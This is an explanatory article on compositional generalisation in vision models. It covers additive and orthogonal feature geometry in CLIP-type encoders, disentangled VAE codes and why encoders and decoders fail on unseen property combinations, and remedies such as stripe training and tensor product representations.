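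CLIP may have learned to ignore small pasted objects without becoming better at recognising the main object when it appears next to unusual objects. The pasted object was never the correct answer in this training, so ignoring it never led to a wrong answer. That strategy fails on GenPairs, whose caption instructions asked for both objects to be the focus of the image, and where the second object can be large and blend naturally into the scene.

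In the DINOv3 experiments, by contrast, the network had to label the pasted objects as well as the original ones. This may explain why plain copy-paste helped DINOv3 on generated scenes while Qu and Xie's version did not help CLIP. The two studies also differ in model, size of the pasted objects and number of categories, so a direct test would have to train CLIP with and without labels for the pasted objects.

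Gairola and colleagues did not try AAS on CLIP, whose associations come from pretraining on web images. Pasting can also be part of pretraining. *Mask-supervised Object-centric Representation Learning with LeJEPA* (2026) cuts an object out of one image, pastes it into another, and trains the network to represent both copies alike. The copies share only the object, so information about the original scene doesn't help the network match them.

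### What pasting cannot supply

COCO's 80 categories form 3,160 pairs, few enough for a program to paste each pair into training images many times. This would be impossible with a much larger vocabulary, so the network would have to generalize from the pasted pairs to pairs it has never seen.

Pasting also can't produce new combinations of object and property, such as a green apple. A program could recolour the apple, but properties such as material or age are harder to edit, and each would need its own method.

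## Additive and orthogonal features

When a combination is missing from training, the model labels it correctly only if a classifier trained on familiar combinations gives the right label at the point where the encoder places it in feature space. Some arrangements of features make this much easier than others.

### How a readable colour can be misread

Suppose an encoder reduces each image to two numbers. The first is +1 for red objects and -1 for blue ones, and the second is +1 for squares and -1 for circles.

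| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Square | (1, 1) | (-1, 1) |
| Circle | (1, -1) | (-1, -1) |

A linear colour classifier divides this plane with a straight line and labels everything on one side red. Several lines may separate the red training examples from the others. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights in small steps and tends towards the max-margin line, which leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples on both sides.

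If the classifier trains only on the red square and the blue circle, the max-margin line runs diagonally between them, and the score for red is proportional to the sum of the two numbers. The red circle scores 1 - 1 = 0, so the classifier favours neither colour. As with the digits that each came in a single colour, the training images don't show colour varying independently of shape.

The classifier now trains on the red square, the blue square and the red circle. The closest red and blue examples are the two squares, so the max-margin line runs vertically halfway between them, and the score equals the first number. The unseen blue circle scores -1, which is correct.

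Finally, suppose the encoder places the blue circle at (0.5, -1). The three training examples are the same, so the classifier is too. It gives the blue circle a score of 0.5 and labels it red. The colour can still be read from the features, because a vertical line at 0.75 separates the red objects from the blue ones, and a probe trained on all four combinations would learn it. The networks trained at moderate coverage had the same problem with new combinations.

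In the table, going from red to blue shifts the features by (-2, 0) for squares and circles alike. After the move, it shifts a circle by only (-0.5, 0). Features with the same shift everywhere have a linear factorisation, which means that they are the sum of one vector per concept value:

$$f(x) = u_{\text{colour}} + v_{\text{shape}}$$

With six concepts of ten values each, 60 vectors would then determine the features of all one million combinations.

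### Two partners per value

If features add exactly, a few familiar combinations are enough to calculate the features of the others. In the grid of four shapes and four colours from the first section, green circles never appear in training, but blue circles, blue squares and green squares do. The vectors for "blue" and "square" cancel out:

$$f(\text{green circle}) = f(\text{green square}) - f(\text{blue square}) + f(\text{blue circle})$$

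Uselis, Dittadi and Oh prove a general version of this in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* For two concepts with *n* values each, two training combinations per value are enough to build linear classifiers that label every unseen combination correctly. With ten values per concept, 20 training combinations are enough to classify the other 80. In the proof, they average the features of each training combination, solve a set of linear equations for each value's vector, and build the classifiers from those vectors.

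The proposition's independence condition requires the 2*n* vectors to span 2*n* - 1 dimensions. A linear classifier can then ignore every difference in shape without losing any difference in colour. CLIP's ViT-B/32 version represents an image with 512 numbers, so it could meet this condition for at most 256 values per concept. The researchers acknowledge that the condition can fail as the number of values grows, and that the vectors for some concepts may occupy only a few dimensions.

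Which partners each value has also matters. The proof uses the wrap-around grid, in which a chain of shared values links every colour to every shape. If red and blue appeared only on circles and squares, and green and yellow only on triangles and stars, every value would still have two partners. But no chain would connect the two groups, so nobody could calculate the features of a green circle.

### Why adding is not enough

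The proposition concerns a classifier built after solving for the vectors. Ordinary training does not include this step and can fail even when the features add perfectly.

Suppose the blue circle stays at (0.5, -1) and the red circle moves to (2.5, -1). The features now add again, because changing red to blue shifts both shapes by (-2, 0) and changing square to circle shifts both colours by (1.5, -2). But the closest red and blue training examples are still the two squares, so the boundary between them is still vertical and the classifier still labels the blue circle red.

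The shape and colour directions in these features are not orthogonal (at right angles), so turning a square into a circle also moves it towards the red side. Whether this causes an error depends on which combination is missing from training. If the classifier trains on both blue objects and the red square, it labels the unseen red circle correctly. In the original table, the two directions are orthogonal, so changing the shape does not affect the colour score.

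### What reliable generalisation requires

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis and colleagues assume that a model already handles new combinations and work out what its features must look like. In their setup, the encoder stays fixed and each concept has a linear classifier trained on some of the combinations. CLIP's text prompts also count as such classifiers.

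Uselis and colleagues set three conditions. Divisibility means that every combination of values has a region of the feature space in which the classifiers give exactly those values. Transferability means that classifiers trained on any permitted training set label all combinations correctly. Stability means that the classifiers assign an image the same probabilities whichever permitted set they were trained on. Transferability implies divisibility, but the researchers list divisibility separately because it limits how small the feature space can be.

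The theorem covers *k* concepts with two values each, which form 2<sup>*k*</sup> combinations. It applies under either of two rules for the training set. One rule permits any set of 2<sup>*k*-1</sup> + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. The other permits any anchor combination together with the *k* combinations that differ from it in one concept. With ten concepts, these sets contain 513 and 11 of the 1,024 combinations. If the three conditions hold for every set that the rule permits, the features must add, and the directions for different concepts must be orthogonal:

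$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \cdot (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

Here *z<sub>c</sub>* is the feature vector of combination *c*, and *u*<sub>*i*,0</sub> and *u*<sub>*i*,1</sub> are the vectors for the two values of concept *i*. The vectors for two values of the same concept, such as red and blue, can be at any angle to each other.

The proof is easiest to follow with the small training sets. If the concepts are colour, shape and size and the anchor is a large red square, the other training examples are a large blue square, a large red circle and a small red square. Only one example is blue, so it must lie at the edge of the gap around the colour boundary, where scores are +1 or -1 by convention. Any combination can be the only example of its colour in some permitted set, and stability means that all these sets lead to the same classifier.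 Every combination therefore has a colour score of exactly +1 or -1, which depends only on its colour.

A max-margin boundary is also perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes. One end of this line is the large blue square. The other end must be the large red square, which differs only in colour, because a point between several red examples would contradict the fixed scores for shape and size. The same argument applies to every pair that differs only in colour. Since the classifier is always the same, the shift from one member to the other is the same for every pair, so the features are additive. The directions must be orthogonal because changing the shape leaves the colour score unchanged.

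The converse also holds for two-valued concepts. There are 2<sup>*k*-1</sup> pairs of combinations that differ only in colour, so any set of 2<sup>*k*-1</sup> + 1 combinations contains at least one complete pair. If the features add and the directions are orthogonal, the members of such a pair are as close as a red and a blue example can be, because a difference in shape or size only increases the distance. The max-margin boundary then falls halfway between them, where it would also be if the classifier had trained on every combination.

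### Correct labels without additive features

The theorem depends heavily on stability. If we move the blue circle in the original table slightly, to (-0.5, -1), the features are no longer additive. But a max-margin classifier trained on any three of the four combinations still labels the fourth correctly, for both colour and shape.

Only the boundary changes. The colour boundary is a vertical line at 0 if the blue circle is missing from training and at 0.25 if the blue square is missing. If an image's first number is 0.1, one classifier would label it red and the other would label it blue.

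The word "requires" in the paper's title is too strong if generalisation only means correct labels on the combinations in the grid. Uselis and colleagues construct features that linear classifiers label perfectly even though the *R*² for additive structure is only 0.32. Exact addition becomes necessary when the probabilities must also agree across training sets, a condition they call stability. They describe stability as an idealisation and suggest studying approximate versions. They argue that some form of it is desirable, because without it a boundary can pass arbitrarily close to an example and retraining can redraw the boundaries completely.

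### How many dimensions the features need

Divisibility alone sets a minimum size for the feature space. To separate all combinations of *k* concepts, linear classifiers need at least *k* dimensions, however many values each concept has:

$$d \geq k$$

Three two-valued concepts show why two dimensions are too few. Each concept needs one line across the plane, and three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but there are eight combinations. In general, *k* boundaries divide a space of *d* dimensions into at most

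$$\sum_{r=0}^{d} \binom{k}{r}$$

regions, which is less than 2<sup>*k*</sup> whenever *d* is smaller than *k*. An encoder could reach the minimum by giving each concept its own axis and spacing the concept's values along it.

This bound describes what is possible, but training may not reach it. Uselis and colleagues tested this by optimising feature vectors directly, without images or an encoder. With a training loss like CLIP's, in which the possible labels compete, the vectors needed close to *k* dimensions for 99% accuracy. With a separate yes-or-no decision for each label, as in Google's similar model SigLIP, they needed about 2*k*.

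The features need many more dimensions if each classifier must give one fixed score to every match and another to every mismatch. For *k* concepts with *n* values each, they need 1 + *k*(*n* - 1) dimensions. With 100 concepts and 100 values each, that is 9,901 dimensions instead of 100. The CLIP and SigLIP models in the study have between 512 and 1,280 dimensions, so they could not give such uniform scores for that many concepts.

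### Measurements on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues measured how closely 28 pretrained encoders from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families match this geometry. The main datasets were dSprites (simple shapes that vary in six ways), MPI3D (photographs that vary in seven) and PUG-Animal (rendered animals that vary in four).

For each concept value, the researchers averaged the features of all images that share it, such as all images of red objects. They then added the averages for each combination and used *R*² to compare the sums with the actual features. An encoder also represents many things the datasets do not label, so the researchers kept only the directions that linear probes use. They rescaled these directions so that no single one could dominate the score. In one constructed example, features with no information about one of the two concepts had an *R*² of 0.99 before rescaling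 and 0.56 afterwards.

| Measure | Pretrained encoders | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to a sum of vectors (*R*²) | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
| Cosine between directions for different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |

The pretrained encoders beat the untrained network on every dataset, but their *R*² scores are far below 1. The constructed example also suggests that a score of about 0.5 is weak evidence of additive structure by itself.

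The cosines are closer to the ideal value of 0. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, and 0.32 to about 71. However, two random directions in 512 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.035, so the pretrained encoders' directions are further from right angles than random ones would be. The comparison with the untrained network shows that training moves the directions apart, while the cosine between directions for the same concept remains much higher, at 0.53 to 0.55.

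To test generalisation, the researchers trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with a higher *R*² tended to have higher accuracy on the held-out combinations. The pattern persisted when the training share ranged from 0.1% to 99.9% of combinations, although it flattened where accuracy was close to 100%. It also appeared when text prompts replaced the trained probes in tests on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO, the collection of unusual adjective-noun pictures that includes the straw bathtub.

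This evidence is correlational, and the two measurements are not fully independent. The same probes determine the accuracy and select the directions in which the researchers calculate *R*², so poor probes could lower both. *R*² did rise as the probes trained on more combinations. A third factor, such as clearer information about each property, might also give a better encoder both more additive features and higher accuracy. To show that additivity itself helps, researchers would need to make an encoder's features more additive without changing the information in them.

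The survey also shows that some concepts vary along very few dimensions. In one CLIP-type model, a single dimension captured at least 95% of the variation among the vectors for the six sizes in dSprites. Six independent sizes would need five dimensions, so this encoder does not meet the independence condition of the two-partner proposition for size. A classifier that picks the nearest value still labels every combination correctly if the values of each concept lie along a line and the lines for different concepts are orthogonal.

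The theorem does not cover these encoders exactly. It applies to concepts with two values, but dSprites has ten colours, so the survey had to use a natural extension to more values. The theorem also assumes that the encoder is fixed and only the classifiers are retrained, so it does not show how CLIP's own training would produce additive features.

The theorem also requires the classifiers to be linear. If an engineer adds layers to an encoder, the theorem applies to the final layer's input, not to the encoder's original features. This matters for DINO, where probes with hidden layers often did better than linear ones.

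### Backgrounds also add to the score

The same geometry applies to an object and its background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) found that, in both CLIP and SigLIP 2, the features of an image combining an object and a background were close to a sum of the object's features and the background's. The background therefore remains strongly represented, which the paper suggests may explain errors caused by backgrounds.

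For a cow on a beach, the score from a classifier with weights *w* would be

$$w \cdot u_{\text{cow}} + w \cdot u_{\text{beach}}$$

The beach has no effect on the score for "cow" only if the classifier's weight vector *w* is orthogonal to the differences between backgrounds. If beaches lower that score, they lower it even when the encoder represents the animal clearly. With additive features, a classifier can ignore the background, but one trained mostly on cows in meadows may still use it.

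### Which colour belongs to which shape

With two objects in an image, a plain sum loses information. A red square beside a blue circle contains the same four values as a blue square beside a red circle:

$$(\text{red}+\text{square})+(\text{blue}+\text{circle}) = (\text{blue}+\text{square})+(\text{red}+\text{circle})$$

No classifier could use such features to distinguish these scenes. The features indicate whether anything in the image is red, but not whether the square is red. The theorem does not address this problem.

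In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis and colleagues found that CLIP's features for a scene with two objects are roughly the sum of one vector per object. On rendered scenes, this sum had an *R*² of 0.84 when the vectors also accounted for each object's position, compared with 0.53 for an untrained network. A sum of vectors for the individual properties reached only 0.71, so an object's vector contains something beyond its separate properties.

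The property vectors were then subtracted from the features. Probes trained on what remained identified individual properties only 5% of the time, down from 94%, but still identified whole objects 85% of the time, down from 96%. CLIP's image features therefore contain information about which properties belong together.

That information does not seem to follow a rule that extends to new objects. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's features from lists of the objects' properties, then tested them on scenes with new combinations. Probes could usually recognise the individual properties from the predicted features, but for image features they never identified more than 20% of the objects. The information may still follow a more complicated rule that these networks could not learn.

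Combining separate vectors also causes problems in image search. When *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) averaged CLIP's text vectors for several objects into a single query, recall among the first ten results fell to 0.094, from 0.230 with ordinary CLIP search.

A single vector per scene can still encode which properties belong together. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-like models from scratch on scenes written as sequences of symbols, then tested them on scenes where every object was a new combination of properties. With 400 possible objects, the models had to be trained on about half of them to recognise the new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, they needed about 30% to 40%. In an appendix, the researchers report similar results for models trained on images.

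The features of the successful models fitted a formula that adds products of property vectors to their plain sum. The products help distinguish scenes that pair the same properties differently. For example, if red and square are +1 and blue and circle are -1, colour times shape is +1 for a red square or a blue circle and -1 for a blue square or a red circle. Adding these products across the objects in a scene gives +2 for a red square and a blue circle, and -2 when the colours are swapped, whereas the plain sum is 0 for both scenes.

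Among about 500 models, those whose features fitted the formula better also recognised more new objects. The same formula, fitted to CLIP and DINOv2, predicted the individual properties of new objects well, but recognition of the objects themselves stayed close to zero.

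## Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation gives each property, such as colour, its own coordinate or small group of coordinates. This is stricter than requiring features to be additive and orthogonal, because the direction for "red" can then still run across hundreds of coordinates. Experiments from 2021 onwards mostly contradicted the earlier expectation that disentangled representations would solve the problem of new combinations. Researchers had expected this because a network that stores colour and shape separately seems to need no examples of the two together.

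### How a variational autoencoder learns a code

In an autoencoder, an encoder turns an image *x* into a short list of numbers *z*, and a decoder trained with it reconstructs *x* from *z*. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), the encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in *z*, and the model samples the number from a distribution with that mean and spread before passing *z* to the decoder.

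Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2016), in *Early Visual Concept Learning with Unsupervised Deep Learning*, gave one term of the VAE's loss an adjustable weight, *β*:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, which is low when the decoder gives the original image a high probability. The second measures how far the encoder's output *q* is from a fixed reference *p*, in which all coordinates are independent and have mean 0 and spread 1. For one coordinate with mean *μ* and spread *σ*, this distance is

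$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mu^2 + \sigma^2 - \ln \sigma^2 - 1\right)$$

A coordinate with mean 0 and spread 1 for every image carries no information and incurs no penalty. One with mean 2 and spread 0.1 incurs a penalty of about 3.8, or 15.2 if *β* is 4. Training therefore keeps a coordinate in use only if it lowers the reconstruction error by more than its penalty, and storing the same property in two coordinates incurs the penalty twice. An ordinary VAE has a *β* of 1. Higgins and colleagues generally needed a higher value to get one coordinate per property, although too high a value mixed the properties again. Codes that carried less information also tended to produce blurrier images.

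Their main dataset, an early version of dSprites, has 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares that vary in horizontal position, vertical position, size and rotation. With *β* at 4, the VAE used five of its ten coordinates: two for position, one for size and two for rotation. None represented shape alone, and the researchers left properties with a few distinct values, such as shape, to later work.

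The loss does not guarantee that size and position end up in separate coordinates. The reference distribution is the same in every direction, so a code that mixes the two in each coordinate can match it just as well.

Another experiment by Higgins and colleagues suggests a more serious problem for rare combinations. They trained a VAE on drawings of an "amoeba" with four arms, whose lengths varied together in pairs. Every arm took its full range of lengths, but some combinations, such as a long third arm with a short fourth one, never occurred. The VAE learned a shared code for each pair of arms instead of a separate coordinate for each arm. The researchers counted this as a success, because the arms in a pair depended on each other in the data. But by the same logic, if nearly every cow in a collection of images stands on grass, the most efficient code may store cow and grass together.

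### Why separate coordinates should recombine

Suppose a code has one coordinate for shape and one for horizontal position. In training, squares appear only on the left, while ellipses appear everywhere. A square on the right should then get the usual values for "square" and "right", both of which appeared in training. Such a code is also a linear factorisation whose directions run along the axes, so a linear classifier could read the shape at any position.

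The argument holds only if the encoder gives the new image those two values and the decoder produces the right image from a pair of values it never received together. Both conditions can fail even when the code is perfectly disentangled on every training image.

### Early support

Higgins and colleagues tested new combinations by training on about 55% of their images. The training set included every size and shape but not every combination. For example, it had no small squares in any position or rotation. To score the code, they encoded two images of the same object that differed in one property. A linear classifier then had to predict from the difference between the codes whether the horizontal position, vertical position, size or rotation had changed. On the missing combinations, a VAE with *β* at 4 did much better than one with *β* at 0.

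This was weak evidence for free recombination. A *β* of 0 removes the second term of the loss, so the comparison was not with an ordinary VAE. The researchers also discarded the lower half of the scores from their repeated runs. More importantly, shape was not one of the four possible answers. If the encoder had represented every small square as a small oval, the classifier could still have detected that the object's horizontal position had changed.

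Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, refined the loss. Raising *β* penalises all the information that the code carries about the image, which is one reason why the reconstructions get blurry. Esmaeili and colleagues gave a separate weight to the total correlation, which measures only how strongly the coordinates depend on one another:

$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_d q(z_d)\Big)$$

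Here *q*(*z*) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and the product is what that distribution would be if the coordinates were independent. With two coordinates, the total correlation is their mutual information, which is the average PMI between them.

In one experiment, researchers removed combinations such as thick 7s or narrow 0s from a set of handwritten digits, and a model trained on the remaining digits could still reconstruct them. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) object in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the experiment did not compare this model with less disentangled ones, which might have done equally well.

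### A decoder that fails with a perfect code

Montero, Ludwig and colleagues ran that comparison. They trained six kinds of VAE with different pressures towards disentanglement, and tested each on reconstructing images of combinations it had not been trained on. They used dSprites and 3D Shapes, which contains rendered images of rooms with an object in the middle.

They removed different amounts of data in different tests. In the easiest test on dSprites, they divided each of the five properties into three bins, giving 243 cells, and removed one: ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in the bottom right corner. In a harder test, they removed every square on the right half of the image, whatever its size, rotation or height. For 3D Shapes, the harder test removed all oblong objects with colours from cyan onwards.

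All the models passed the easy test and failed the harder one. Their disentanglement scores varied widely but had no relation to success. On the harder test, the more disentangled models replaced the square with the most similar shape from that part of the image, while the others tended to draw a blob in the right place.

The researchers also removed the encoder and gave a decoder the true value of each property. It still failed to draw the missing combinations, and since its input was correct, the decoder must have caused the failure in this experiment.

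Holding out squares on the right removes only a sixth of dSprites, so the training set still covered about 83% of the combinations of shape and horizontal position. With that much coverage, accuracy on new combinations usually exceeded 90% in the grids of Uselis, Dittadi and Oh. But their task was to classify images, which is easier than drawing them, and their missing combinations were spread evenly over the grid. In dSprites, the missing combinations formed a solid block, so a square at the far right had no near neighbours in the training set. The 3D Shapes results suggest that distance matters, since reconstructions were better for cyan oblong objects, whose colour is close to a familiar green, than for magenta ones.

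Training a network only to reconstruct images might do little to make it learn how properties combine. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues therefore designed another task, in which the model receives two images and must redraw the first with one property copied from the second. In this table, a higher error means a worse image.

| Removed from training | Disentanglement score | Error, training combinations | Error, removed images |
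|---|---|---|---|
| One small cell of combinations | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| All combinations of two chosen values | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| A whole range of one property | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

A disentanglement score of 1 means that each coordinate tracks only one property. The second row has the lowest of the three scores, so we cannot tell from this experiment whether a more disentangled code would have helped. The last row does not test recombination, because the property values are new.

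### Encoders that misplace new combinations

A follow-up study, *Lost in Latent Space* (Montero, Bowers and colleagues, 2022), obtained better codes with the same copying task. Many models scored above 0.95, and some almost exactly 1. The table shows one type of model, the Wasserstein autoencoder (a variant of the VAE), on five sets of missing combinations. Errors can be compared within a dataset but not between datasets.

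| Dataset | Removed combinations | Disentanglement score | Error, training | Error, removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Squares on the right | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| 3D Shapes | Pill shapes in blue or purple | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| 3D Shapes | Certain floor colours with certain wall colours | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D | Cylinders in half of the positions on one axis | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
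| MPI3D | Cylinders and spheres with a salmon background | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Even with nearly perfect codes, the error on squares on the right was 22 times the training error. The models usually got the position correct but the shape wrong.

Montero, Bowers and colleagues then examined where the encoder had placed these images. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, the codes for the missing combinations had shifted towards the codes for familiar combinations. The code for a square on the right, for instance, could end up among those for other shapes. On MPI3D the shifts were smaller, but the codes were more scattered than usual.

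Two further tests isolated the encoder. In one, the researchers dropped the decoder and trained the encoder to output the true value of every property. In the other, they trained a whole model on all combinations, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder with some combinations missing. The encoder failed on the missing combinations in both tests. Together with the 2021 result, this means neither the encoder nor the decoder can be relied on to handle a new combination, even when the other works from the correct values.

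Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested a much wider range of methods in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* and reached a similar conclusion about encoders. They compared 17 approaches, some trained without labels and others with full labels, using about 30% of the data for training. The models had moderate success on simple datasets such as 3D Shapes and did much worse on more realistic images. The final prediction step worked when the researchers gave it the true properties instead of the encoder's features, so they traced the errors to the encoder.

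Other studies found similar results. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested classifiers on new combinations of shape and size, using codes from several models, one of them trained with full labels. Accuracy was often no better than chance, and linear classifiers almost never beat it. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), an independent study that removed combinations at random also found that disentanglement in VAEs was uncorrelated, or even negatively correlated, with success on new combinations. *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations* (2023) found encoders unreliable on unfamiliar data at every level of disentanglement, although it tested new colours rather than new combinations.

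### Properties that share pixels

The models in the table did best when the two properties in the missing combination affected different parts of the image. In 3D Shapes, the floor's colour and the wall's colour determine separate sets of pixels, so a network can learn each one without combining them. With a different rule for copying properties, the error for these combinations rose only from 5.1 to 6.4, while the error for blue and purple pills rose from 5.9 to 214.4.

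By contrast, whether a given pixel is white depends on the object's shape and position together, and a small change in either can change the pixel's color. Montero, Bowers and colleagues call such properties interactive.

The amount of missing data probably does not explain this pattern. On MPI3D, the salmon backgrounds removed about a sixth of the remaining combinations of shape and background, while the failed test removed only about an eighth of the combinations of shape and position. The researchers also considered whether shape was difficult because it takes a few unrelated values instead of varying smoothly. But CascadeVAE, which has separate codes for discrete and continuous properties, also failed on squares on the right.

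But interaction alone does not make a combination impossible. In a simpler dataset of circles only, the researchers removed all circles from a patch in the middle of the image. Horizontal and vertical position also determine the same pixels, yet the error rose only from 116 to 158. When they removed circles from the top right corner instead, it rose from 114 to 4,313. A gap in the middle has training examples on all sides, so the model can interpolate. When there were two shapes and only one was missing from the middle, the error rose from 130 to 268.

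A photograph of a skateboard beside a cat combines two separate things, as do the tests that combine a floor and a wall. Success in those tests is therefore little reason to expect success with green apples, where the color and the shape belong to the same object.

### How later layers remix a perfect code

In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) investigated why a decoder fails when its input is correct. Their network receives two coordinates, *x* and *y*, and has to draw a blurred dot, or "bump", at that position in an *N* × *N* pixel image. The training data includes every value of *x* and every value of *y*, but no bumps in a central square of the image.

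The coordinates are disentangled by construction, since separate units encode *x* and *y*. Liang and colleagues tried several encodings. One used two numbers, while others used a vector for each coordinate, which *Vector-based Representation is the Key* had proposed as the way to combine disentanglement with generalisation. All the encodings largely failed in the missing region.

Instead of one bump at the requested position, the networks drew several, each sharing either its *x* or its *y* with the request. The output was close to the sum of two others:

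$$D(x, y) \approx D(x, \bar{y}) + D(\bar{x}, y)$$

Here *D* is the decoder, and the bars mark an average over the training inputs. The network had memorised the training images and was overlaying images with the right *x* on images with the right *y*. It used both coordinates correctly but combined them with "or" where the task required "and".

To find where the coordinates became mixed, the researchers measured how each layer's output changes when *x* or *y* changes slightly. If *g<sub>xx</sub>* and *g<sub>yy</sub>* are the squared lengths of these two changes and *g<sub>xy</sub>* is their dot product, the score is

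$$1 - \frac{|g_{xy}|}{|g_{xx}| + |g_{yy}|}$$

The score is 1 when the two changes are at right angles and falls to 0.5 when they are identical. It declined from layer to layer, so the network gradually lost its initial orthogonality. The layers also stretched and squeezed the space of positions, most of all in the missing region. A disentanglement score for the code alone cannot detect this mixing, because it happens afterwards.

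This seems to conflict with the circles experiment, in which a model handled a gap in the middle. That model may have succeeded because it had a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the code to every position in the image and attaches that position's coordinates. The decoder therefore doesn't have to learn from examples which position in the image a value of *x* corresponds to.

### Drawing each property separately

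Liang and colleagues found two ways to make the network generalise, both of which lead it to represent each coordinate as a picture before combining them. A bump is the product of a vertical stripe at *x* and a horizontal stripe at *y*. For a pixel at (*u*, *v*) and a bump of width *s*,

$$e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2+(v-y)^2}{2s^2}} = e^{-\frac{(u-x)^2}{2s^2}} \times e^{-\frac{(v-y)^2}{2s^2}}$$

A network that can draw any vertical and any horizontal stripe only has to learn to keep their overlap, and the same rule works everywhere in the image.

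The first remedy changes the architecture so that each value of *x* and each value of *y* gets its own *N* × *N* grid of weights, the same size as the image. Two penalties keep these grids simple. One favours grids built from only a few patterns, and the other discourages large variation within those patterns. With both penalties, the grids developed stripes, and the network could draw bumps even when the missing region was a corner. Without the penalties, the same architecture had the lowest error on familiar positions and the highest on new ones. Most of the improvement came from the penalty on variation, but using both worked best.

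The second remedy changes only the training data, by adding images of single stripes. A network trained on stripes alone drew a plus sign, the sum of two stripes, at new positions. After the researchers added some bumps from outside the missing region to the training data, it drew proper bumps inside the region too. Its early layers produced stripes and its later layers reduced them to their overlap.

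The stripes also greatly reduced the number of training images needed to place 90% of the shapes correctly. With bumps alone, that number grew roughly with the cube of the image width, so doubling the width required about eight times as many images. With stripes and bumps together, it required only about twice as many.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a toy problem and don't expect the remedies to work everywhere. Stripes are possible because an image can show a horizontal position without a vertical one. But no photograph shows an apple's colour without some shape, or a person's age without a face. The experiment explains how a correct code can fail to help, but its remedies have no obvious counterpart for most properties of real objects.

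### Separate networks for separate properties

A classifier doesn't have to generate images, so it can separate properties more simply, by using a different network for each. Madan and colleagues (2020), in *When and How Do CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations?*, trained networks to recognise an object's category and viewpoint. On category-viewpoint combinations missing from training, two separate networks did better than one shared network.

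A likely reason is that a shared network has to preserve information about both category and viewpoint, so it can use viewpoint as evidence about the category. A separate network trained only on categories can discard viewpoint, which makes this shortcut less readily available. But it doesn't have to discard it, and if one category appears mostly from the front, a front view still helps to predict that category.

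Using a separate network for each property also adds many parameters. With seven properties, the seven networks have 600% more parameters than one. Camposampiero and colleagues propose Attribute Invariant Networks, which add only 16%, and report an accuracy improvement of 23.43% over ordinary networks. The parts for different properties must share most of their weights to add so few parameters, so a large gain doesn't require complete separation.

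These results also limit what can be concluded from the encoders' failures in *Lost in Latent Space*, because each encoder used the same layers for all properties. Separate or partly separate encoders might have placed the missing squares more accurately, but the study did not test this.

### Roles and fillers

*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (August 2026) addresses the interactive properties on which disentangled models failed. It builds on tensor product representations, or TPRs, which store each property as a pair. The role is the kind of property, such as colour, and the filler is its value, such as yellow. An object is the sum of the products of its fillers *f* and roles *r*:

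$$O = f_{\text{yellow}}\, r_{\text{colour}}^{\top} + f_{\text{triangle}}\, r_{\text{shape}}^{\top}$$

Each product is a table of numbers. If the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, multiplying the object by a role returns the filler:

$$O\, r_{\text{shape}} = f_{\text{triangle}}$$

The colour term disappears because the product of the colour role and the shape role is zero. The same multiplication would return "triangle" for a triangle of any colour, including one that never occurred in training.

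The paper gives the example of finding the shape of the yellow object in a scene. Suppose the scene contains a red square, *O*<sub>1</sub>, and a yellow triangle, *O*<sub>2</sub>. The query first looks for an object whose colour is yellow by calculating

$$f_{\text{yellow}}^{\top}\, O\, r_{\text{colour}}$$

If the fillers are also at right angles and have length 1, the result is 0 for the red square and 1 for the yellow triangle. The query then applies the shape role to the matching object and retrieves "triangle". Attention, which transformers use to select relevant information, works similarly, but an ordinary transformer has to learn from examples what to match and what to retrieve.

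This design addresses the remixing that Liang and colleagues found, because a fixed rule keeps colour and shape apart after encoding. The encoding itself can still be wrong. If an encoder stores a square on the right as an ellipse, the query will return "ellipse".

### The supervision each method needs

The methods differ greatly in how much someone has to know about the training images.

| Method | What training requires besides ordinary images |
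|---|---|
| *β*-weighted VAE and the loss of Esmaeili and colleagues | No labels, but suitable weights for the loss |
| Copying task in the two Montero studies | Pairs of images, the name of the property to copy, and the correct result |
| Encoder trained to output properties | The value of every property in every image |
| Grids of weights for each value | The exact coordinates of every bump |
| Training on stripes | The coordinates, plus images that show one property alone |
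| Separate networks and Attribute Invariant Networks | A label for each property to be recognised |
| Tensor product representations | A way to divide each object into roles and fillers |

The VAEs train without labels, but choosing *β* is difficult without them. Higgins and colleagues found that reconstruction quality is a poor guide to disentanglement, and their own disentanglement score required images with known properties.

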